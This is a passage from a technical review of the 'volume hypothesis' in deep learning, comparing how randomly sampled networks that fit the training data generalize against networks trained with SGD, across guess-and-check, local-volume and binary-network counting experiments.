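Here $P$ is the probability that training ends in a region. Suppose 90% of $S$ by volume generalizes well, and training ends in that part 99% of the time. The odds of generalizing well are 9 to 1 by volume and 99 to 1 after training, so volume contributes a factor of 9 and training a factor of 11. This example would narrowly fail one version of the hypothesis that Scherlis and Belrose consider, which requires volume to contribute the larger factor.

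*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) presents an older version of the volume explanation, based on basins of attraction. A minimum's basin contains all the starting points from which training reaches it. For gradient flow, the volume of the basin is the probability of ending at that minimum, so this version describes where training ends without explaining why. Low-loss volume is a separate quantity. With a single parameter, for example, two minima can each attract half the starting points even if the low-loss interval around one is ten times as long as the interval around the other.

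### Simple functions and small exponents

A related claim is that random parameters usually give simple functions. Pakman and colleagues report that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of randomly chosen parameters producing a given function varies by many orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. Mingard and colleagues later found that pushing networks toward a "chaotic" regime weakens this bias toward simple functions and harms generalization.

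Unlike this simplicity bias, the volume hypothesis depends on the dataset. If we kept the training set but reversed every test label in a two-class problem, the same random networks would be just as simple, but their test accuracy would fall from, say, 90% to 10%. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias when the target is simple.

A short calculation shows how the consequence follows. Suppose a random draw computes the target function with probability $p$. A network with an error rate above $e$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-e)^n$. Among the networks that fit, the expected share with an error rate above $e$ is therefore at most

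$$\frac{(1-e)^n}{p}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 175 examples are enough to bring the share with more than 10% error below 1%. If $p=10^{-100}$, about 2,230 are enough. Pakman and colleagues trace this kind of argument to two papers from 2024, in which $1/p$ acts as the number of candidate functions.

Mingard and colleagues also argued in 2021 that SGD samples functions almost as a Bayesian learner would. Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that the approximation behind this claim requires infinitely wide networks.

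The volume hypothesis also differs from the Bayesian preference for a small learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how quickly low-loss volume shrinks as the loss threshold $\varepsilon$ decreases. If two regions have low-loss volumes of $\varepsilon^5$ and $10^{-6}\varepsilon^4$, the second has the smaller $\lambda$, but it also has the smaller volume until $\varepsilon$ falls below $10^{-6}$.

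### Neighborhoods instead of fibers

A fiber usually has zero volume because it has fewer dimensions than the parameter space, as with the hyperbolas of $f(x)=uvx$. Experiments therefore measure the volume of the set of parameters that classify a finite set of inputs correctly, or that keep the loss or outputs within a tolerance. For $f(x)=uvx$, the parameters with $uv>0$ give every nonzero input an output of the same sign as $x$, and they fill half the square $|u|,|v|\le1$.

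The result still depends on $\mu$. For example, a classifier that outputs the sign of $wx+b$ might be trained on the input $1$, labeled positive, and the input $-1$, labeled negative. If $w$ and $b$ are both uniform between $-1$ and $1$, 75% of the classifiers that fit this data also label the input $0.5$ positive. If only the range of $b$ changes, to between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, 97% do.

In ReLU networks without biases, the scale of each layer doesn't affect the predicted classes, so it doesn't change the accuracy of guess and check, but it can strongly affect training.

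### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, named the volume hypothesis and tested it by guess and check. They drew the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and kept the networks that fit the training set. Each task had two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training examples. With more than 10,000 parameters, the network could fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test examples, so there were solutions that generalized badly. Yet the random networks that fit the training set had test accuracies similar to those of networks trained with SGD.

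This similarity depended on normalizing the weights and comparing only networks with similar training losses. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD would do much better if networks weren't matched by loss, because most guesses had higher losses. But the hypothesis concerns typical solutions, and if SGD tends to find solutions with lower normalized loss, that tendency is part of its bias. They also found similar accuracy with gradient-free searches on larger training sets, but noted that this doesn't directly support the hypothesis. A search that improves its weights step by step doesn't sample $S$ in proportion to volume.

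Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights for SGD were also a problem. Weights between $-1$ and $1$ give this network large outputs. Once the predicted classes are correct, the logistic loss is nearly flat at such outputs, so training almost stops. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
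| SGD, starting weights between $-1$ and $1$ | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Random networks that fit the training data do far better than chance, so the architecture contributes a lot, but they make more than four times as many errors as trained networks. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from such random networks. It improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from standard starting weights. In this experiment, SGD moved from typical solutions to rarer ones that generalize better.

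Peleg and Hein then varied width and depth in LeNets, multilayer perceptrons and small ResNets, with up to 32 training examples from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD. Width had little effect on how well random networks generalized, apart from a slight gain for LeNet on CIFAR-10, or on the probability that a guess fits the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Adding layers consistently made random networks generalize worse, while trained networks got worse or stayed the same, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. They don't claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

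Chiang and colleagues' conclusion that width also helps random networks depended on how they normalized the loss. When Peleg and Hein instead divided the outputs by an estimate of how steeply they can change with the input, the accuracy of random networks at a given loss fell as width increased.

Guess and check can't settle the question for large training sets because it would take too many guesses. If predictions were uniformly random, fitting 16 two-class examples would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 would take about four billion. Fitting 600 examples with ten classes would take around $10^{600}$.

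### Volumes around trained networks

Another approach needs less computation. It starts from a trained network and measures the volume of the region around it. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* introduced the basic method, which Scherlis and Belrose refined. They move the weights in a random direction until the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new predictions reaches a fixed value, and record the distance $r$. For $N$ parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions. They weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights, because directions that don't affect the predictions would otherwise make it infinite.

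For the Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated that a random draw from the starting distribution lands in the trained network's neighborhood with probability

$$10^{-360{,}000{,}000}.$$

The threshold was a divergence of 0.01 nats. This is about 12 factors of ten per parameter, some of which may reflect how far training moved the weights, because a Gaussian density is 270,000 times lower five standard deviations from its center than at the center.

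The estimated probability covers only one neighborhood. Including permuted copies would still leave it tiny, since a layer of 1,000 hidden units has only about $10^{2568}$ orderings. Including different networks that predict equally well could add far more. The small probability isn't evidence against the volume hypothesis, which compares solutions that generalize well with solutions that fit the training data equally well but generalize poorly, and those that generalize poorly might be even rarer.

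The estimate is probably also much too low. Suppose a million-dimensional ellipsoid has radius 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times that of the unit ball. But a line from the center in a random direction almost always reaches the surface at a distance of about 1.41, because it has components along the short axes. Estimating the volume from that distance gives a factor of only about $10^{150{,}000}$. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using gradient statistics from the optimizer Adam to sample flatter directions more often. They don't know how much error remains.

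The volume also grew with the threshold $\varepsilon$ approximately as $\varepsilon^{N/2}$, as it would at a minimum without degeneracy. This isn't evidence against degeneracy, because $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in any fixed direction where the divergence grows quadratically. A finite sample of such directions therefore gives the exponent $N/2$ even if many other directions are flat.

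Scherlis and Belrose compared two networks with 3.4 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, one of which they "poisoned" by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both networks fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalized worse and had a smaller local volume by the end of training. This fits the hypothesis that volume explains generalization. But the poisoned network is only one kind of bad solution, produced by a special loss, and small bad regions could be numerous enough to have more total volume than the large good ones.

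In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) asked what happens when the extra data have correct labels. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset, then measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on a smaller fraction stayed low. They set the region's boundary at a training loss of 0.1 in most experiments and used 500 random directions for each volume estimate.

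When volume was measured using the loss on 60 MNIST images, networks trained on only those images had larger volumes than networks trained on more. Yet a network trained on 60 images reached a test accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for one trained on all 60,000. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. With little data, solutions that generalize better exist but occupy smaller regions. Adding data raises the loss of the large, poor solutions, so the better ones become the largest that remain. Poisoned networks almost always had smaller volumes than normal ones, even when only about 3% of the data had wrong labels.

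For networks trained and measured on the same $D$ examples, the largest radius fell approximately as $D^{-0.18}$ on MNIST. At that rate, a thousand times as much data reduces the radius to about 28% of its earlier value, which shrinks the volume by a factor of around $10^{129{,}000}$ in a network with 235,000 parameters. The exponent depended on the method, changing to $-0.26$ with a loss threshold of 0.01 and to $-0.09$ without scaling each random direction to the size of the network's weights. This scaling gives each network its own unit of volume, so the volumes aren't probabilities under a single $\mu$. The main pattern on MNIST persisted without the scaling.

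The pattern failed on two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97. At larger data sizes, training sometimes found networks with smaller volumes than those of networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions with a large total volume. That could be true, but their method measures one region at a time, so it can't check this or determine what share of all solutions generalizes well.

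### Counting networks with binary weights

Methods from statistical physics can estimate the total volume of solutions at each test accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) did this for a small fully connected network on spiral data. Among networks with zero training error, those in the largest part of parameter space had very high test accuracy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more tasks and found that typical low-loss networks generally generalized better than networks trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough, which is a reason for caution about applying the result to large models.

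Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile this result with that of Peleg and Hein. Their convolutional networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each restricted to $1$ or $-1$, so volume becomes a count of networks. Even the smallest architecture has about $10^{22{,}866}$ of them. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates $g(A,Q)$, the number with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, without listing them all:

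1. Flip a few weights at random and compute the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability $g(\text{old})/g(\text{new})$, or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ at the current accuracies by a factor $f>1$.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs of accuracies about equally often, replace $f$ by $\sqrt f$ and continue until $f$ is almost 1.

If one pair of accuracies has a thousand times as many networks as another, the walk visits both equally often only when the estimate of $g$ for the first is also a thousand times the estimate for the second. The longest run took 645 hours.

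The balanced training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. The number of networks that fit the training set perfectly peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a randomly chosen one would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that peak. For comparison, the same architectures were trained with BinaryConnect, which updates real-valued weights but uses binary ones to compute the output. The table shows results for the smallest architecture, trained on the full dataset at each step.

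| Dataset | Images | Random solution | Gradient training | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

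The comparison covers three architectures, two datasets, and training with either full or random batches, for a total of 12 series. The gap narrowed in all 12 between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 images, it narrowed in eight and widened slightly in four. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows.

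The ratio of the random solutions' error rate to the trained network's makes this conclusion less clear. With full-batch training on MNIST, this ratio was higher at 600 images than at 30 in all three architectures. On Fashion-MNIST, it was lower at 600 in all three. Gradient training on 300 images also did better than random solutions fitted to 600 in all 12 series.

The size of the gap also depends on how well gradient training works, as the dispute over starting weights showed. Pakman and colleagues used one optimizer and one learning rate, and accuracy with random batches varied by up to 10 points between runs. Better tuning might widen the gap. Binary weights remove the continuous directions of a fiber, so these counts can't measure how rescaling or flat directions affect the volume of an ordinary network.

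### Whether the results conflict

Chiang and colleagues and Peleg and Hein studied the same data sizes, and their conclusions do conflict. The better starting weights settle this in favor of Peleg and Hein. (Fan and colleagues cite both papers as confirming that random guesses generalize like trained networks, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found with standard starting weights.)

Differences in data size can explain part of the disagreement between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues, but the binary-network experiments don't fully reconcile them. In those experiments, gradient training still did better by 5 to 14 points at 600 images, whereas Yang and colleagues generally found typical solutions to be better than trained ones. The reversal could come from more data, continuous weights, narrower networks or a weaker SGD baseline. An experiment would have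 to change these one at a time to identify the cause.

We'd expect the gap to shrink even if volume played no special role. By the earlier bound, nearly every network that fits enough data generalizes well if the target has a positive probability, however small, so random solutions and trained networks both approach perfect accuracy. A better test is how many examples each needs to reach the same accuracy. On this measure, gradient training was at least twice as efficient as random sampling at 600 images.

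The local volumes that Fan and colleagues measure are different from the total counts, and the two can differ greatly in grokking. In modular arithmetic, the volume around the trained network fell steadily while its test accuracy rose. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that high-volume states have an especially strong advantage in grokking. Both findings can be right if the generalizing solutions occupy many small regions and the memorizing solutions occupy a few large ones.
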